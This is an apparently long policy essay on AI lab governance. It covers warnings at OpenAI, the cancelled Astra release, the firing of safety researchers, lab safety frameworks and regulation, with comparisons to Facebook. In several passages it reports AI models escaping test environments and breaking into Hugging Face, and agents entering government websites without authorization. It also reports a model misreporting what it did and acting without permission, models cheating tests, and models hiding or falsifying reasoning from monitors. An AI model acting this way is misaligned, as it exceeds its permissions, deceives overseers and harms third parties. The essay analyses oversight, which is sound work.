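Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to messages seen by The New York Times and reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). If the employees are right,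 the outcome was "refused", and the expected downside of acting on the warning was a later release.

OpenAI had further chances to act. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company's own technical report on the breach says it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. In October, OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay supports the two employees, although it is easier to build a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

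Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times article. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

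### Findings that held back a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of problems its researchers had found in testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

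This is the best evidence that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise. Its deception tests then mostly tracked progress, but this time deception was one reason OpenAI stopped the launch of a model that was otherwise an improvement. The outcome counts as "adopted". The published reports do not reveal whether Jain could have stopped the launch alone or needed Altman's agreement.

Outside pressure was also unusually strong. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The commercial sacrifice was also limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by November.

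In April of that year, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said it did this because the model's hacking ability had leapt. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

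The restriction was partly temporary. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had two months to repair their software before others got similar tools. Anthropic has published its reason for the restriction but not the internal debate, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff had to argue for it. A limited release can also be good publicity, since it suggests the product is powerful.

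### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was in a public dispute over dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

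Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and wrote that he had tried to follow policies the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning visible to human monitors. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it. IT didn't, and Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

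*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. A company could reasonably object to employees discussing confidential work in messages that delete themselves, but the setting alone doesn't show what anyone shared. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. There isn't enough public evidence to decide who is right.

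The dismissals can weaken safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak and others wrote that former colleagues no longer knew which contacts with outside experts were allowed, and asked OpenAI for clear rules. Meta's researchers had faced a milder form of this problem after Haugen's leak, when the company closed discussion groups and added reviews. Both companies had a real interest in keeping secrets, and at both it became riskier or slower for staff to share a finding.

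Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for passing on safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

### What staff told Axios

By late November, the concern had spread well beyond three people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

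The sources described two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. A safety team that loses this evidence is in a worse position than Facebook's integrity staff, who could at least count views of misinformation after the fact.

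Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that had drawbacks. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

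The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss their concern as the view of a few unhappy employees. But they were anonymous, and Mills does not describe any specific proposal that executives rejected. The report is good evidence of what many staff feared in November 2026, but it provides little evidence of how much influence they had. Anthropic's delay to training would be a clear success for safety staff if they had asked for it, but the spokesperson did not say they had.

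### How far the comparison with feeds holds

The comparison is closest when an AI lab trains a model on users' approval. A thumbs-up is as easy to collect as a like and has the same weakness, because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. A chatbot may be even more vulnerable to this than a feed, because reinforcement learning directly trains it to write what users approve of. Facebook's ranking could only choose among posts that people had written, so publishers and political parties had to notice what it rewarded and change what they posted.

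The pressure to launch looks similar too. OpenAI's executives gave the release schedule as their reason for pressing on with the tests, and Turley set a target for daily users in his Code Orange, soon after a safer model came out. OpenAI's competitors can catch up within months, so a delay may hurt it more than a small loss of sessions hurt Facebook.

Founders have great power in both industries. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Altman had no such control at OpenAI in 2023, but the board still could not keep him out after firing him. Fortune reported that under Anthropic's plan for going public, a company held by its seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than electing a majority of the board. A founder who cares about safety can use this power to protect unpopular findings, as Zuckerberg did when he accepted lower usage to show people less politics,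 but staff still depend on what that founder wants.

The comparison is weaker for launches. Facebook's teams tested many separate changes to a feed, and integrity staff could ask for a single weight to be lowered. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each combining many adjustments. A tester who disliked HH's tone had to argue against the whole update, including its gains elsewhere. But senior people are more likely to pay attention to a rare, important launch, and a company can return everyone to the old model in a day.

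AI labs also publish more of their testing than social media companies did. OpenAI releases safety results with its major models, and it published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach about a month after disclosing the breach. Facebook never gave comparable details about most of its 2020 emergency measures. But publication helps only with the problems a company chooses to test for, and OpenAI was not testing for flattery in April 2025.

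The methods that feed companies used work less well for rare harms. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update raised that rate by a fifth, to 0.084%. An A/B test would need about 600,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard. Detecting an increase from 50% to 51% in the share of users who return the next day would take only about 40,000 per group. A company running a small test could therefore detect the commercial benefit but miss the additional 112,000 people showing these signs.

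No A/B test can measure the harms that worry many safety researchers most, such as people losing control of a very capable system, because those harms have not happened yet. Facebook's staff could show executives how many views of misinformation a change would prevent, and executives could weigh that against a loss of MSI. An AI researcher may have only a worrying result from a simulated task and an argument about what it means for the next model. Executives can more easily call that evidence speculative, but they might not get better evidence until the harm occurs.

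A feed change also can't hurt users until it reaches them, so Facebook's launch review came early enough to prevent harm. A launch review at an AI lab may come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the two employees who had warned about monitoring were asking for changes to the testing itself.

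## Rules inside AI labs that give safety staff authority

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had no power to pause the tests on their own. OpenAI gave some staff that power in August 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Automated detectors now check every token (a word or piece of a word) that OpenAI's more capable models generate while using tools in training or tests. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

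Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, and nobody has to convince an executive first. But the rule covers only alerts. Labs decide whether to train or release a model by following their safety frameworks, which are their published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, relies on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

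| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Research teams under the head of safety | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | The same experts and colleagues who comment on the draft |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| Who else can step in | The board and its safety committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some reports |
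| What the company publishes | Test results and its reasons for a major release | The Risk Report, with redactions, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments can recommend more safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The chief executive can also decide without the group's advice, so the group can't block a decision by delaying. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when the chief executive rejects it.

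In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts disagree more about whether to call the change disbanding than about how the work is organized. Facebook divided the work of its Civic Integrity team in a similar way in 2020, and the team's staff then had less chance to challenge decisions that affected several teams. Having the research leaders report to one person may reduce that problem at OpenAI.

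The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the advisory group. Delaware's attorney general set out the committee's authority in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The other three members also sat on OpenAI's board, according to an Associated Press story republished by SecurityWeek. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

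Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this condition the most important. Both conditions would be valuable if directors used them. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the story on SecurityWeek, that the committee could request delays until the company had met certain safeguards, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

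At Anthropic, a staff member called the responsible scaling officer approves training and release decisions together with the chief executive. Read literally, this gives the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree, or who can remove the officer. Once the officer and chief executive approve a Risk Report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the internal feedback, so directors can see any objections colleagues raised. At least 200 employees see the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it, but Anthropic decided some of the information was too sensitive.

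The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, so it can replace directors who ignore a serious warning, though this is a slow way to stop a launch. Its trustees are not allowed to own the company's stock directly. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026).

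Under the October 2026 filing to go public, the seven founders hold a majority of the vote on most other matters until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, Fortune reported. The Trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signs the Risk Reports and is one of the seven founders, so he also shares control of most shareholder votes.

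Google DeepMind and Meta describe their decisions in less detail. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test for dangerous capabilities and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. If a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, a company governance body must accept the safety case before general release. A September 2025 revision extended such reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to senior managers, who review evidence from researchers inside and outside the company. Neither document gives the researchers who run the tests a veto or requires the company to publicly disclose when managers overrule them.

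### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If the company couldn't introduce the required safeguards immediately, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

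Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. If a less careful rival is close behind, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider pausing.

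Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a pause would hand the lead to someone worse. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and the promise now lapses when commercial pressure is strongest. A safety researcher at Anthropic, who previously only had to show that the safeguards fell short, may now also have to convince the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer that pausing would do some good.

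As a partial substitute, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. OpenAI also has an exception for careless rivals, but with tighter conditions. It may relax its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

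### Stop authority

Suppose users prefer an update of a lab's chatbot to the current version in 55% of comparisons. The lab also runs 1,000 test conversations with simulated users who hold a dangerous false belief. The current version encourages the belief in 40 of them and the update in 60. The lab's limit is 5%, or 50 conversations.

| Version | Users who prefer it to the current one | Encourages the false belief |
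|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 4.0% |
| Update | 55% | 6.0% |
| Update after retraining | 52% | 4.5% |

Under an advisory rule, the safety team reports the 6% failure rate and recommends waiting. The head of product replies that 60 failures is not far above 50, which is fair, because an update with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would produce 60 or more failures in about 9% of such tests. The executive in charge weighs an uncertain harm against a clear gain in user approval and launches the update, much as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that flattered users.

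Under a stop rule, the update can't launch above the limit unless a board committee grants a written exception. The product team now wants better evidence, so it pays for 4,000 test conversations. If the update fails in 240 of them, the rate is still 6%, but an update within the limit would do this badly by chance in fewer than one test in 300. The team retrains the model with less weight on users' approval and launches three weeks later with a smaller gain in popularity. The safety team had the same data under both rules, and the stop rule changed only who had to produce more evidence and what happened in the meantime.

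The labs' main frameworks would not supply this stop rule. OpenAI's covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's is also limited to catastrophic risks. OpenAI's board committee could step in, but only if it heard about the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's authority extends to a chatbot that would hurt people's mental health.

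If Facebook's integrity staff had had the power to block changes, they might have preserved the daily limit on group invitations, which the company lifted in December 2020 because it slowed growth. That power would not have helped Anna Stepanov in April 2020, when Zuckerberg refused to extend the change in how the feed rewarded reshares. The reward was already part of the feed, so there was no launch to block. Most integrity proposals also sought to change something already in place. A veto protects whatever is already running, which is why the "Eat Your Veggies" review could hold back integrity staff so effectively. Safety staff at AI labs would get more use from a veto because they are more often trying to stop something new.

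False alarms are the main drawback. If 10 of 100 updates were harmful, a test that caught 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would stop 8 harmful updates and 9 harmless ones. Because more than half of the delays would achieve nothing, product teams would soon ask for a looser limit. Staff could also veto products they dislike for other reasons, a worry that Facebook's managers had about its engineers.

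### A line to the board

A head of safety who reports to the directors can give them findings that executives have not softened or withheld. Anthropic uses this kind of direct reporting for suspected violations of its responsible scaling policy. Its board gets quarterly updates on them, and staff can take a complaint about the responsible scaling officer to a director.

In November 2020, Guy Rosen rejected Samidh Chakrabarti's proposal to study posts attacking the election's legitimacy. A right to go to the board would have given the proposal a second hearing while the groups were still growing. But that right probably would not have prevented the 80% cut to Sparing Sharing, because Zuckerberg made that decision himself, and directors he could replace were unlikely to overrule him on a ranking weight.

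Directors meet infrequently and know less than the staff, so this route is slow and works best for large decisions. A head of safety who often bypasses the chief executive may also stop getting early notice of plans.

### Thresholds set in advance

Limits are easier to agree on before anyone knows how much money a model will make. OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when the company told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the threshold (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a model at that level.

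OpenAI announced later that month that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued where it met new security requirements, but much of it remained paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold.

The threshold clearly had some force, although the Hugging Face breach was pushing OpenAI in the same direction. But the company had to write many of the requirements after it needed them. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it announced the rewrite when Astra was already close to that level. A company that defines safeguards under deadline pressure can choose ones it can meet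 quickly.

Anthropic had the opposite problem. Its first policy required tests every three months, which led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff must now argue that a model is safe enough, which allows better evidence but leaves more to judgement. By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

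Facebook could have agreed in 2018 to stop rewarding any reaction that proved to be, say, twice as common on misinformation as on other posts. It might then have changed the formula in 2019 based on the data on angry reactions, without a debate about the value of different emotions. A threshold would not have saved the Common Ground project, because the review process also blocked the classifier for hyperpolarized content, so Facebook had no measure to set a limit on.

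A threshold also gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly, because a weak test is less likely to find a dangerous ability. OpenAI slowed work on Astra before it had proof of one, which removes much of that incentive. If a company must act whenever it can't rule out a danger, it can't use a weak test to avoid acting.

### A reserved budget or share of compute

Staff with their own budget can run a test or build a safeguard without asking the executives whose plans it might delay. OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team was supposed to work this way, but it covered only a fixed share of the computing power the company had in 2023. The new monitoring, by contrast, uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running models rather than training them). If the monitored inference made up half of OpenAI's total computing, the monitoring would use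 about 10% of the total. The computing power for monitoring grows automatically as the company runs more tests, and staff don't have to request it each time because OpenAI requires monitoring for the work it covers.

In August 2021, Zuckerberg turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying at Instagram because staffing was tight. A reserved budget might have changed that decision, but it would not have changed his rejection of a ban on beauty filters, which didn't depend on a shortage of engineers.

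Resources reserved for one team can sit idle while another has urgent work. The reserved amount can also become the most a team is allowed to use. Meta let its advertising enforcement team give up revenue without asking, but only up to a set amount. A lab that reserves a share of compute for safety should therefore treat that share as a minimum and let staff ask for more.

### Launch criteria and executive pay

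A lab can also include safety in its ordinary definition of a successful product. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Such a criterion works like a guardrail metric. Engineers see the result during development and can fix a problem before it becomes a dispute between teams.

Until late 2019, growth experiments at Facebook were undoing integrity staff's improvements to ranking. Launch criteria could have stopped some of those experiments, but such criteria would not have extended the "hate bait" demotion from groups to pages. The policy team's recorded objection was about which publishers would lose reach, and a better score for reducing hateful comments would not have resolved it.

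Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy ties executives' pay to safety. A safety bonus would probably influence middle managers more than top executives. For an executive with $50 million in company shares, a 2% rise in the share price would offset the loss of a $1 million safety bonus, and founders usually hold much more stock than that.

Tying pay to a metric also increases the temptation to improve the metric instead of the product. Facebook's prevalence figures counted only content that broke its rules, so a manager paid to reduce prevalence could have benefited from narrower rules. The people who define and measure a harm should therefore not work for people whose bonuses depend on that measurement.

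### Written reasons for every override

If an executive must explain in writing why a launch should go ahead against advice, the board can later compare the explanation with what happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, which is especially useful because staff then know what evidence should reopen the decision. But an executive could write the justification without mentioning that the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

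OpenAI has also proposed written safety arguments before the launch review stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

Facebook might have agreed to change the weights of emoji reactions in 2019 if an executive had been required to sign a reason for refusing. The executive might have found it hard to explain why an angry reaction should keep earning four times as many points as a like. But when Public Policy objected to changes to group recommendations in July 2020, it put its fear of accusations of bias in writing, and its objection still prevailed.

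Courts can order companies to hand over such records, so executives may settle disputes in conversation, send everything through lawyers or discourage staff from making formal recommendations that would need an answer. Writing out reasons also takes time, so a lab would have to limit the requirement to sufficiently serious advice.

### Protection from dismissal

A veto is worth little if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this weakness because its members serve for a year and then depend on the company's leadership for reappointment. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible violations of its policy from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises help whistleblowers, but they don't clearly protect a responsible scaling officer who follows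 every rule from being replaced for refusing approval too often.

A stronger version would require a board committee's consent before the company could dismiss its head of safety or dissolve the safety team. Such a rule might have saved Facebook's Civic Integrity team in December 2020, or at least made Rosen defend the reorganisation to people outside management. It would not have saved Twitter's ethics team, because Elon Musk had bought the company and could replace anyone whose consent he needed.

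Protection also makes it harder to remove someone who is biased, careless with secrets or bad at the job. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The case shows why the company can't entirely give up the power to dismiss safety staff. If a committee had examined the evidence first, the researchers' colleagues would have had more reason to trust the outcome, whatever it was.

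### Internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposes that they adopt a structure for managing risk that is common in other industries. The teams that build a product form the first line and manage its everyday risks. Risk and safety specialists form the second line, and they advise and challenge the builders. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than to senior management.

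Schuett applied the idea to AI labs in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. They check whether the process behind a release decision works, for example whether the monitors were running, but don't make the decision themselves. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quoted. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of training runs with a list of monitored runs, without having to predict the model's abilities.

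Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It regularly reviews internally how it applies its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review doesn't cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had signed a Risk Report without checking whether the report's conclusion was right.

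By following a sample of demoted Facebook posts, an auditor could have discovered that some stayed at the top of the feed, a problem that a data scientist found in 2019. An audit would not have changed Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop penalising misinformation, since the company's documents already showed that its hoax detection worked.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain undue influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI lab, where many of the people who understand the tests well enough to audit them helped design them. Auditors hired from elsewhere are more independent, but they may need months to learn to recognise misleading test results.

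## Laws, auditors and disclosure rules that back safety staff from outside

An AI lab can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. If staff cite the framework against the chief executive, the company may change it or replace the staff. A company can't change a law or a government order by itself. Two such laws or orders that apply to social media companies give certain employees direct access to directors and make those employees harder to remove. Facebook's integrity teams had neither protection.

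### Europe's compliance officers

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests posts, contribute to harms such as illegal content, damage to elections and threats to children's well-being. They must then reduce the risks, for example by changing the ranking. An outside firm audits them once a year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion.

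Article 41 requires each company to have compliance officers who are independent of the teams that run the service. Their head reports directly to the management body, can warn it about risks, and can't be removed without its approval. *DSA Recital 99*, an explanatory passage in the law, justifies this by citing the systems' complexity and risks to society. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the management body is accountable for the officers' independence, and the company must give regulators the name of their head. Regulators would therefore learn if the head were replaced.

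The protection against removal depends on the management body's willingness to disagree with the chief executive. An Irish subsidiary provides Facebook in the EU, so its directors are presumably the ones who must approve a removal, and they are unlikely to defy Zuckerberg. The compliance officers also can't stop a ranking change they think is dangerous. They can tell the directors, but the law doesn't require the company to wait.

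The clearest case of the law changing a product involved TikTok Lite, a version of the app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024 and rewarded users with points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings that month because it suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they were addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

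The rewards encouraged people to use the app more, much like the engagement goals at Facebook, and TikTok gave them up in less than four months because of pressure from the Commission. If the Commission's suspicion was right, TikTok's compliance officers had either not objected to the launch or not been able to delay it.

The law may also have protected some human review at Meta, which exempted EU products when it began automating its risk assessments in 2025.

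### The 2019 order on Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in its 2019 order on Facebook, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal and deals with privacy rather than ranking. It required Facebook to appoint compliance officers who could be removed only by a new privacy committee of the board, "not by Facebook's CEO or Facebook employees", in the FTC's words. Zuckerberg and the officers must each certify every quarter that the company is complying. Anyone who signs a false certification can face civil and criminal penalties.

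The committee's members can't be officers of the company, and shareholders can remove them only for cause and by a two-thirds vote, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove them alone. An outside assessor, whom Facebook selects and the FTC approves, looks for gaps in the privacy programme and reports to the committee every quarter. The law firm Hunton notes that Facebook must also conduct and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before introducing it.

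After the order took effect in April 2020, Facebook's privacy compliance officers had much more protection than its Civic Integrity team. Guy Rosen split up that team in December after discussing it with other executives, but he would have had to go to the board committee to remove a privacy compliance officer. Facebook's experience shows that a company can operate with a few employees whom the chief executive can't dismiss, though it doesn't show that the privacy staff won more arguments.

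The evidence that the order changed Facebook's procedures is stronger than the evidence that it changed its products. Meta's reviewers could hold up launches, but the company has not published a list of the ones they stopped. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the outside assessor had found. It proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. That would have given someone outside the company the power to stop launches, and Meta fought the proposal in court. Two years later Meta began automating the reviews. As Hunton summarises it, the order requires a documented review but doesn't specify that a person must do it.

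In return for Facebook accepting the order and paying $5 billion, the settlement also released the company and its executives from a wide range of other claims. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against the settlement, called this a "legal shield" and could not find another Commission order with a release as broad, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

### State laws on AI labs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies some of these ideas to AI. Most of its duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Executives can still weaken the framework's rules, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

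The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company above the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a profitable model. Publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent.

Requiring a company to follow its published framework also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written legal compliance documents separate from the better-known frameworks that contain their broader commitments. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, complained that Anthropic's compliance document was a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's reply and summarises his defence of the document as a need for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger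 version of SB 53 than California passed. Both men have a point, since a lab that faces fines for missing its own targets will want some it can always meet, but staff can then enforce only those.

SB 53 more directly protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from such a risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

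Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, tell them each month what the company has done in response, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. A report through the SB 53 process should have reached the directors within three months, if the danger was serious enough to qualify.

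The law has gaps that would have mattered in some of the known disputes. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would have been little help to the testers who thought ChatGPT had become too flattering. It also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely tell, so it wouldn't clearly protect contacts like those at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Frances Haugen faced a similar gap. Harmful ranking broke no US law, so her complaints were about misleading investors.

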